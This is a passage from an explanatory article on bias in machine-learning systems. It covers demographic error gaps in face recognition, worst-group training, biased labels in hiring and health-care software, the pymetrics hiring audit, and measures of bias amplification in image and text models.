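The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the disparities had persisted in NIST's latest results even though the leading algorithms had changed. Age estimation from photographs, a related task, has improved more. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups fell among newly submitted algorithms.

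NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page on its continuing tests, explains how a shortage of training examples can cause the false matches. An algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group, so a threshold that suits everyone else lets too many of those pairs through. One possible reason is that the training data included few photographs of that group, which left the model few examples to learn from in telling its members apart. Some indirect evidence supports this. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, and Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which Western and Asian systems each did better on their own populations. Developers presumably have easier access to local faces, but nobody outside the companies can confirm this without their training data.

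The error rate for a broad group can hide a higher rate for a subgroup. In the British police test described earlier, the false positive rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The police database also ran version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, which quotes the supplier as saying that the upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

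When software searches a database, the risk of a false match depends on who is in the database as well as on the training data. If a fraction m of comparisons produce a false match and the database holds N people, the chance that a search returns the wrong person is about N × m, as long as that product is small. Grother gives an example of a database with 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for the first group and 1 in 10 million for the second, and there are no false matches between the groups. If the software runs 1,000 searches for people from each group who are not in the database, it returns about 200 false positives for the first group and 8 for the second.

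If the police had photographed only 10,000 people from the first group, false positives for that group would fall to about 100. A group can therefore be harmed both by having too few faces in the training set and by having too many in the police database. Investigators who trust a false match can arrest the wrong person. At least nine such arrests had been documented in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

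A stricter threshold can make the gaps between groups hard to detect. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, notes that the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police showed no statistically significant differences by race, age or gender at a threshold of 0.6 or above. Differences appeared at lower thresholds, and the force had used 0.55 in its ten trials between 2016 and 2019. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) likewise reports that the police's replacement software showed no significant bias at particular settings. However, a difference can also be "not significant" because there were too few errors to compare.

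### Other reasons for unequal errors

Photo quality affects false non-matches more than false matches. NIST explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and that a camera at the wrong height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Extra training pictures may make a model more tolerant of such images, but better lighting or an adjustable camera addresses the problem more directly. Poor image quality can also increase false matches. Grother shows two different people receiving a high similarity score when one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels.

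Some faces are inherently harder to recognize. Identical twins look alike no matter how many of them a developer photographs, and young faces change quickly. Grother reports that in a test of a Clearview AI algorithm, searches ten years after the first photograph missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males who were young teenagers when first photographed. Results were best for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. The database was balanced by sex and age group, so a shortage of teenagers in the test does not explain the result. A shortage in the training data may still have contributed, since few collections include photographs of the same child taken ten years apart.

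Wrong labels can create apparent errors as well as real ones. If a database lists one person under two identities, a correct match between the two records counts as a false positive. A group with more of these duplicates in its records will seem to have a higher error rate than it does. Prejudice is a separate problem. If a model recognises an accent accurately but still scores it lower, more recordings of that accent would not fix this.

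Subramonian and colleagues analysed a mathematical model that separates several of these causes. Each group has its own share of the data, amount of random error in the labels, spread of features and true relation between features and answers. Error rates can differ even between groups of equal size. Making the model larger does not always close the gap, and the researchers cite earlier work in which larger models made fewer errors overall but did worse on minority groups.

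Developers can check whether a group has too few examples by adding more in stages and testing the system after each addition. If the error rate keeps falling, the group needs more data. If it levels off well above the rate for other groups, the cause is probably the photographs, the labels, the difficulty of the cases or missing context. Developers can also train a separate model for each group on equal numbers of examples. Any gap that remains cannot be due to one group outweighing the other or to a difference in the amount of data.

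Both checks require enough people to test on. In its iris recognition results, NIST left out every race except white and Black because its samples of the others were too small. A small sample can also make a system look more accurate than it is, since a system that makes no mistakes on 50 people could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers who cannot collect more data can change what training minimises. In distributionally robust optimisation, they look for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible:

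minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f).

The name refers to a guarantee that holds when the mix of groups in a population changes. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest value, so a limit on the worst group's loss also limits the average loss for any mixture of those groups. The guarantee covers only the losses measured in training, and losses may still be higher for new people from the same groups.

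One common procedure gives each group a weight q_g and updates it during training. It measures each group's loss L_g, multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η controls the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the reweighted loss. Groups with high losses gain influence until the model improves on them. Balancing instead gives every group the same weight throughout training, regardless of its loss.

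If the detector's only input is the word, it can do no better for the worse-off group than to flag half the posts at random. This cuts group B's error rate from 90% to 50% but raises group A's from 10% to 50%.

Suppose instead that the detector can also recognise a friendly greeting, which appears in 80% of group B's posts and 10% of group A's. Within each group, the greeting is equally common in abusive and harmless posts. It therefore appears in 95 posts by A and 40 by B. About two-thirds of these 135 posts are abusive, so a detector trained in the ordinary way ignores the greeting and flags them all. Among fixed rules, clearing every post with the greeting is best for the worse-off group.

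| Rule | Group A's errors | Group B's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 10% | 90% | 14% |
| Flag half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flag posts without the greeting | 18% | 26% | 18.4% |

Using the greeting cuts group B's error rate by 64 points but lowers average accuracy by 4.4 points, or 44 extra mistakes per 1,000 posts. The kind of mistake also changes, because the detector now misses about 90 abusive posts that it used to catch. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm those posts do and to whom, which the formula leaves out unless the developer builds it into the loss. With perfect context, the error rate would be 10% for both groups and overall, so average accuracy would not fall.

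Worst-group training also requires a group label for each person in the data. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) that image collections usually lack these labels. Annotators often guess them from appearance, and many datasets reduce gender to two categories and race to a few. If the worst-off people are a subgroup that nobody recorded, such as Black women in a dataset labelled only by race, their losses are averaged with those of a larger group, which hides how high they are.

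Very large models pose another difficulty because they can memorise the training examples. A model that has memorised all 50 of group B's posts has almost no training loss on them, so the procedure gives group B little weight even if the model fails on the group's next post. Developers can stop training earlier or penalise large parameter values more heavily. In their simplified setting, Subramonian and colleagues found that a particular penalty or training time may be best for keeping a shared model from widening the gap between groups.

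Noisy labels cause the opposite problem. If a fifth of a group's labels are wrong at random, a model that gives the right answer every time will still appear wrong a fifth of the time. That group may still have the highest loss whatever the model does, and the procedure will keep shifting weight towards it and away from groups for whom the model could still improve.

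## Labels taken from past decisions

Many labels record a decision that somebody made about a person. A company's files show whom it hired, a hospital's show whom it treated, and a police force's show whom it arrested, which depends partly on where officers patrol. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the decision. If the people who made the decisions treated a group unfairly, an accurate model will repeat the unfairness.

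### Why deleting the group column fails

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women, all equally suited to a job, applied to a company, and its managers hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A developer deletes the gender column and trains a model on the CVs to predict who was hired. Softball appears on the CVs of 40 women and 10 men. The managers ignored it, but they hired only 18 of the 50 softball players (12 women and 6 men), or 36%, compared with 72 of the other 150 applicants, or 48%. A model that uses only this feature will therefore score softball players lower, including the ten men.

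In symbols, let D be the recorded decision, x the features left in the data and g the group. The model estimates

P(D | x) = Σ_g P(D | x, g) · P(g | x).

Deleting the column removes g from the inputs, but the labels still contain the unequal treatment, P(D | x, g), and the other features predict the group, P(g | x). Softball players are 80% women, so their score is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. With enough such features, the scores approach 30% for women and 60% for men. The features in Ceccon and colleagues' census data, described earlier, predicted gender reliably enough for this to happen.

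Amazon abandoned a recruiting tool that showed bias against women. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, says in an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A* that the tool had learned this bias from its training data and that Amazon almost deployed it. Outsiders could not examine the data and labels, so the case is weak evidence about exactly how such a bias arises.

Employers can train hiring software on later job performance instead of hiring decisions, but performance ratings are also human judgements. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist who studied hiring software, warns in Ray (2019), *As Algorithms Battle Biases*, that the people who wrote the reviews "may not have been very good at doing evaluations". A company also has no performance records for the people it turned away, so if its managers rejected capable women, the data contain no evidence of how well those women would have done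 the job.

### When cost stood for medical need

The best-documented case of a misleading label comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to predict who will need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and label, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

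The software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and the hospital treated this prediction as a measure of need. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those between the 55th and 97th percentiles to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

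As a forecast of spending, the score was fair. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. If R is the score, C the later cost and H the later burden of illness, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, white], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white].

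Both statements can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients were insured, so lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that problems with transport, work and childcare keep poorer patients from getting care, and that distrust and doctors' prejudices also reduce treatment. More data on Black patients would not have solved the problem, since the software already predicted their costs well.

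To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These often-quoted figures come from the simulation, not from a retrained model.

The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

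| Label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The model became better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so the choice of label depends on the programme's purpose. A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy, because it leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

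Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health among them, the figure would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without adding race to the inputs or changing the training method. The researchers could measure the bias only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

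### Hiring software at 156 employers

Vendors of hiring software seldom let outsiders see their decisions, but pymetrics gave its records to a Stanford-led team and agreed that it could not veto the findings. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

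Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. The company trains a model for each client, using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model therefore gives higher scores to applicants who play like the existing staff. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The researchers treat the others as rejected, because positions received 2,404 applications on average, probably too many for recruiters to read.

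They looked for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 US employment guidelines. The rule divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the result, called the impact ratio, is below 0.8, regulators may investigate. An employer that hires 10% of male applicants would therefore need to hire at least 8% of female applicants.

In a small sample, a low ratio can be due to chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also required a z-score of at least 1.96:

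z = (s_top − s_g) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_g + 1/n_top)],

where n_g and n_top are the numbers of applicants in the two groups and p is their combined selection rate. Suppose a model recommends 60% of one group and 45% of another, a ratio of 0.75. With 50 applicants in each group, z is 1.5 and the gap could easily be luck. With 500 in each, z is 4.7. Testing hundreds of positions also produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied a standard correction for this. It reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82.

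| Group | Recommended overall | Positions with enough applicants to test | Positions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

The flagged positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. These shares are higher than the shares of positions flagged, no doubt partly because a gap is easier to detect where many people apply. If the models for these positions had recommended everyone at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have gone forward. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that is the share of applications. The share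 of Black applicants who applied to at least one flagged position was 30.7%.

The problem was more common in some occupations than others. After the correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions were flagged for Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Gaps between men and women were rarer, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect the true numbers of affected people and positions to be higher. The true percentages could be higher or lower, depending on who chose to answer. Many applicants also lived in other countries, where the American four-fifths rule has no legal force. Even in the United States, a low ratio may justify an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally.

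### Why pooling hides the gaps

The ratio for Black applicants across all positions combined is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which passes the test. The company's own researchers had already pooled its results and also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling misapplies the guidelines, under which each job is assessed separately.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of four jobs. For one job, the model recommends 31 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, a ratio of 0.52. For each of the other three, it recommends 60 Black and 58 white applicants. Across all four jobs, it recommends 211 of 400 Black applicants and 234 of 400 white ones, a ratio of 0.90, so the severe gap in the first job is no longer visible in the combined figure.

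Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Such strong reversals seem to have been rare in the actual data, since only four positions were flagged for white applicants. But small advantages in other jobs are enough to hide a large gap, as the four-job example shows. Under official guidance for New York City's law on hiring software, auditors are apparently supposed to merge data from several employers, which would also hide such gaps.

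### Rejected by every employer

Pymetrics stores each applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so its clients do not judge an applicant independently. An unlucky or atypical performance counts against the applicant at every client. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one employer used, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

If k employers decide independently and employer j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, the chance that all of them reject a given person is

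(1 − s_1)(1 − s_2) … (1 − s_k).

If decisions were independent and the recommendation rate were 50%, roughly the overall average, the chance of being rejected every time would be about 6% for four applications and 0.1% for ten. In the data, 10% of people who applied to four positions were rejected every time, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. The relative gap is much larger for ten applications, but that figure is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom had no recommendation, while the figure for four applications is based on 35,712. Most applicants (84%) applied to just one position, so they could not be rejected repeatedly within this dataset.

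Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with a field experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate at which applicants were rejected by every company closely matched the formula. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

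The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline's team designed the invented CVs to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Even independent recruiters would repeatedly reject a poorly qualified applicant. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their finding on shared rejection is limited because they had no measure of applicants' quality. Reusing game results must link the outcomes to some extent, but the study cannot show how much of the excess this causes.

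To find out whether applying more widely would help, the team had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants and obtained results for 939. Each of them was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions linked to their actual choices by shared applicants. They needed 25 applications, rather than the 10 expected if the models' decisions were independent, to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%.

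The four-fifths rule does not address this harm because it compares groups. A vendor could reject the same individuals at every employer and still pass if those individuals came from each group in proportion. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) therefore proposes that American regulators collect data on which candidates are rejected and how much those rejections overlap across employers.

### Did the training data cause the disparities?

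The hiring study measures outcomes, and Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that it contains "no causal evidence" to explain its findings on race. She guesses that the way people play the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pump up balloons, and someone who has been poor may approach risk differently from someone who has always been financially comfortable. Bana also suspects that the employees used as positive examples were not very diverse, but the team had no data on them.

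This explanation fits the mechanism described above, in which a model copies past hiring decisions without data on anyone's race. To test it, researchers would need the employees' data so that they could retrain the models on a more diverse set of staff, or on a fairer measure of performance, and see whether the gaps narrowed. Without such a test, it is equally possible that the games themselves cause the gaps.

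Another possible cause is that pymetrics tested its models on the wrong population. According to *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the company checked each model against the four-fifths rule before using it and discarded any that failed. It ran the check on a pool of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. The audit, which pymetrics funded and some of its staff co-wrote, found that the software carried out this check as promised. But applicants for a particular finance job in London may play differently from the pool, so a model that passed the check can still fail the rule in use. The company said it also monitored results after deployment, but the audit did not examine that monitoring.

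The results may not apply to other hiring software either. HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought* points out that games are a popular screening method but not the dominant one. Software that reads CVs has different inputs and often different labels.

### Compared with human recruiters

Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Frida Polli, the founder of pymetrics, made the main argument in its defence in 2019, when she told Ray that "most common hiring practices fail the 4/5ths rule", so software that merely meets it is an improvement. Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook, who all worked for hiring-software companies, likewise argue that critics should compare carefully designed tools with the biased human process they replace.

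Comparing the tools with human recruiters is reasonable, but the Stanford-led study has no data on how recruiters would have treated the same applicants. The researchers therefore go too far when they write in their summary that the tools "increase racial bias". Their paper cites Kline and colleagues, who found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Setting that figure against the 10.6% of pymetrics positions that were flagged would be misleading, because Kline's team compared equally qualified fictional applicants, whereas the four-fifths test compares real applicants whose qualifications may differ.

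*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) provides more direct evidence from CV screening for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. It compared the company's human screeners with a conventional model trained on the company's past data. The model selected applicants with a higher predicted chance of being hired if interviewed, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the screeners did. The chance of being hired also favours the status quo as a measure of quality, because it depends on whom the company's interviewers chose to hire.

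Li and colleagues also built a model that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain, such as those from groups or backgrounds the company has seldom interviewed. It improved on the human screeners in both hiring rates and diversity. Interviewing these applicants produces labels that past decisions could not provide, because the company learns how people it would previously have rejected perform at interview.

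## How a trained model exaggerates patterns in its data

If managers treated women unfairly, a model trained on their decisions can treat women just as badly. It can also treat them worse by exaggerating the pattern in the data, which is called bias amplification. Part of the cause is then how the model learned or how people use it, so better data alone may not remove the bias.

### From 70/30 to 100/0

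Suppose a label holds for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, the groups are the same size, and the model knows only each person's group. The most accurate rule gives the label to everyone in group A and no one in group B. It is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for giving the label to everyone or to no one. The model may have learned the correct probabilities, 0.7 for group A and 0.3 for group B, but applying a threshold of 0.5 exaggerates the difference by turning them into yes-or-no answers.

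Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a way to measure this. In slightly simplified notation, with groups g and labels t, it is

BiasAmp(G→T) = 1/(|G||T|) × Σ_g Σ_t [y_gt Δ_gt − (1 − y_gt) Δ_gt],

where Δ_gt = P(t̂ | g) − P(t | g).

|G| is the number of groups and |T| the number of labels. P(t | g) is the share of group g that really has label t, and P(t̂ | g) is the share to which the model gives it, so Δ_gt is the model's overshoot. The switch y_gt is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than chance would produce, meaning that P(g and t) is greater than P(g) × P(t). Otherwise it is 0, which reverses the sign of the overshoot. Giving too few labels to a group that already has few therefore also counts as amplification. The arrow means that the group influences the predicted label. A companion measure, T→G, covers the reverse case, in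 which a model guesses someone's group from the label.

The example has two groups and one label. People in group A who have the label make up 35% of everyone, more than the 25% expected by chance, so y is 1 and the overshoot is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. For group B, y is 0 and the overshoot is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Because y is 0, the sign is reversed, giving 0.3. The two values add up to 0.6, and dividing by 2 (two groups times one label) gives 0.3.

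A model that sampled from its probabilities would avoid this exaggeration. It would give the label at random to 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so the measured exaggeration would be zero on average. However, accuracy would fall from 70% to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. The same choice arises with language models. If a model gives "she" a probability of 90% after "the nurse said that", it will write "she" nine times in ten when it samples, and every time if it always picks the most likely word.

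A model can score zero and still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold, yet the false positive rates of the two racial groups they compared differed widely. The measure can also miss amplification when the data are balanced. If half of each group has the label, but the model predicts it for 70% of one group and 30% of the other, the two errors cancel out. In simulations in *DPA* (2024), which presents an alternative measure, the score for balanced data stayed at zero however biased the model was.

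### Cooks, keyboards and ovens

The idea that a trained model exaggerates patterns in its data goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a model on photographs labelled with an activity and the person performing it. Men did the cooking in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in 16% of the model's descriptions of new ones. Across 212 activities, the skew towards one gender grew by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7.2 points where one gender had more than 70% of the roles, although it grew for fewer than half of the activities. In a similar test on 66 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, the skew grew by 3.6 points on average.

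The model scored combinations of activity and person and chose the one with the highest score. This often helps, because a spatula is easier to recognise in a scene that looks like cooking. But the kitchen can also influence the prediction of the cook's gender.

In 2017, Zhao and colleagues measured amplification by comparing shares in the training labels with shares in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the COCO predictions and found that this measure could mislead. Men were 70% of the people shown with keyboards in the data and 83% in the predictions, but the measure couldn't show that this rise came from errors in predicting gender. The model predicted "man" too often in pictures of keyboards, while it predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The measure also treated ovens as a male object because men were 56% of the people shown with them. COCO has about two and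 a half times as many men as women, so 56% is low and ovens are associated with women.

The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold so that the shares matched, amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction method reduced it only to 0.021. Most of the COCO result therefore came from the decision step, as in the 70/30 example.

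Wang and Russakovsky also trained their own COCO model and masked the people in the pictures. With nothing masked, gender had no measurable amplifying effect on which objects the model reported (0.0009, margin of error 0.0017). The model's predictions of gender from the objects did amplify bias, by 0.027, and this rose to 0.049 when the people were fully masked, because only their surroundings were visible. Most applications don't need to predict gender, and those that don't predict it can't amplify bias in this second way.

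### When the group is easier to see than the answer

A real photograph contains evidence besides the person's group. Suppose each photograph in the 70/30 example also contains a clue, such as a blurred object in the background, that points to the right answer equally often in both groups. The most accurate model ignores the clue if it is right less than 70% of the time and follows it if it is right more often.

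| How often the clue is right | Group A given the label | Group B given the label | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |
| 80% | 62% | 38% | −0.08 |
| 100% | 70% | 30% | 0 |

When the clue is fairly good, the model makes the groups look more alike than they are. If the clue is right 80% of the time, the model misses a fifth of the people in group A who have the label (14% of the group) and wrongly assigns it to a fifth of those who don't (6%), so it labels 62% of the group instead of the true 70%. Amplification is therefore a danger mainly when the evidence about the answer is weaker than the evidence from group membership.

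In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) found much the same in experiments with artificial groups. They took a standard collection of small pictures in 100 categories, randomly labelled half the categories "positive" and half "negative", and trained models to tell the halves apart. They made two groups by inverting some of the pictures so that they looked like photographic negatives. Positive pictures were inverted with probability ½ − ε and negative ones with probability ½ + ε, so ε controls how strongly group and label are correlated. At ε = 0.2, 70% of the ordinary pictures and 30% of the inverted ones are positive. Models can easily detect inversion, and one trained to do so was right 96% of the time.

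The models consistently amplified the pattern when ε was between 0 and ½. They did not amplify it at ε = 0, where the data had no pattern, or at ε = ½, where the pattern already held without exception.

Hall and colleagues then tested models with 8 to 110 layers. Amplification was high in the smallest models, lower in medium-sized ones and higher again in the largest. They suggest that a small model has to rely on whatever is easiest to recognise, here the inversion, while a very large one can learn both signals and uses the group to make its answers more confident. The penalty on large weights had a similar effect. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy will get more amplification than necessary.

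Once the training set was reasonably large, adding more data reduced amplification. Models trained on very small sets also showed little amplification, probably because they had memorised chance features of the sample and missed the general pattern. These models were also the least accurate, so their low amplification is not a reason to prefer them.

Training time had a large effect on amplification. At ε = 0.3, a model early in training did well on pictures that fitted the pattern and very badly on those that didn't, because it had learned to recognise inversion and little else. As it learned more about what the pictures showed, amplification fell, then rose slightly near the end. Hall and colleagues next swapped the roles, so that the model had to detect inversion and the picture's content defined the group. The correct answer was now easier to learn than the group, and the early model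 dampened the bias.

For a more direct test, they blended two pictures into one:

I = η I_group + (1 − η) I_class.

I_class shows the thing to be recognised, I_group reveals the group, and η sets how visible each picture is. When I_group was faint, the models reduced the bias. Amplification began to rise once I_group was more visible than I_class, and became positive at higher values of η.

These controlled experiments use an artificial problem with two groups and two answers, and the explanations for the effects of model size and training data are partly guesswork. The main finding probably carries over to photographs of people, where a person's apparent gender is often easier to see than a small object in their hand. Hall and colleagues advise developers to consider amplification when choosing model size, penalties and training time. To do so, developers need to know which group each test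 example belongs to.

### A theory based on errors

The mathematical theory of Subramonian and colleagues, part of which came up earlier, uses a different definition. They compare the gap in error between two groups when one model serves both with the gap when each group has its own model:

ADD = |R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|.

R₁ and R₂ are the expected errors on groups 1 and 2, f is the shared model, and f₁ and f₂ are the separate models. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. If the gap in expected error between the groups is 2 points with separate models and 6 points with the shared model, the ratio is 3.

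According to the theory, the gap widens because a shared model has to compromise, using a single set of weights for groups that differ. Amplification can occur even when no misleading feature distinguishes the groups. It can also occur when the model's parameters and the data's features both outnumber the training examples. Subramonian and colleagues tested their formulas on artificial data and coloured pictures of handwritten digits, and the predictions fitted well. However, the formulas describe linear models, and amplification in modern neural networks may partly work in other ways.

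The two definitions can give opposite results for the same model. The hate-speech detector described earlier, which sees only one word and flags every post, makes errors on 10% of group A's posts and 90% of group B's. Separate detectors would make errors on 10% of each group's posts, so the whole gap comes from using a shared detector, and the second definition counts this as unlimited amplification. On Wang and Russakovsky's measure, the same detector scores −0.4, a reduction in bias, because it flags both groups at the same rate when 90% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's were actually hate speech. The definitions can also lead to different advice about when to stop training. Subramonian and colleagues found that stopping early can keep the error gap from widening, whereas Hall and colleagues' models tied groups to answers most strongly early in training.

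### Do image generators amplify stereotypes?

Critics often accuse image generators, which produce pictures from written prompts, of amplifying stereotypes about occupations. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models, to generate 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations, then compared the pictures with US workforce figures. In the ten male-dominated occupations, women hold an average of 20% of the jobs but appeared in only about 5% of the pictures.

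The pictures also showed too few women in the ten occupations that women dominate. Women hold 81% of these jobs on average, but 58% of the pictures showed men. The third generation, SDXL, drew hair stylists as women 31% of the time, when the real figure is 92%. Gupta and Brown call all of these differences amplification. But a model that turns a mostly female job into a mostly male one is not exaggerating a stereotype about that job, and a general lean towards men fits both halves of the result better. (Software judged the gender of the faces. It agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures, though software of this kind has a record of taking darker-skinned women for men.)

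Workforce figures cannot show whether an image generator has exaggerated its training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that the generator may simply have copied a skewed collection of pictures. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the baseline matters by having a language model fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then comparing the same answers with three baselines. The model amplified bias by 0.137 compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", by 0.037 compared with Wikipedia, which was part of its training text, and by −0.125 compared with US labour statistics.

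Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, were able to use the right baseline, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from a public collection of captioned web pictures called LAION. For each of 62 occupations they calculated

|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in training pictures whose captions name the occupation. Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones, so engineers score 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

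But the captions differ from the prompts that researchers use, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Almost 60% of the captions state the person's gender, and people tend to state it when it is unexpected. Captions state gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. The pictures whose captions leave gender out are therefore more heavily male. Among engineers, women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions stated gender and 10% of the rest. The model also generated women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. Some words also differ in meaning between captions and prompts. In the captions, a "president" may run a company or a local association, but the model drew heads of state.

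Seshadri and colleagues therefore compared the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions were more like the prompts. They also used the captions as prompts.

| Training captions used | Prompts | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Short and neutral | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state gender | Short and neutral | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Short and neutral | 6.76 |
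| Both restrictions | Short and neutral | 4.35 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
| Those that don't state gender | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 makes the model look better than it is, because a caption that mentions a woman largely determines the gender in the output. The figure for captions that don't mention gender, 2.05, is more informative and still small. The comparison also left out occupations in which the majority gender changed between the data and the output, so it is weak evidence about whether the model favours men in general. For two of the four prompts, the gap that remained after both restrictions was too large to attribute to chance.

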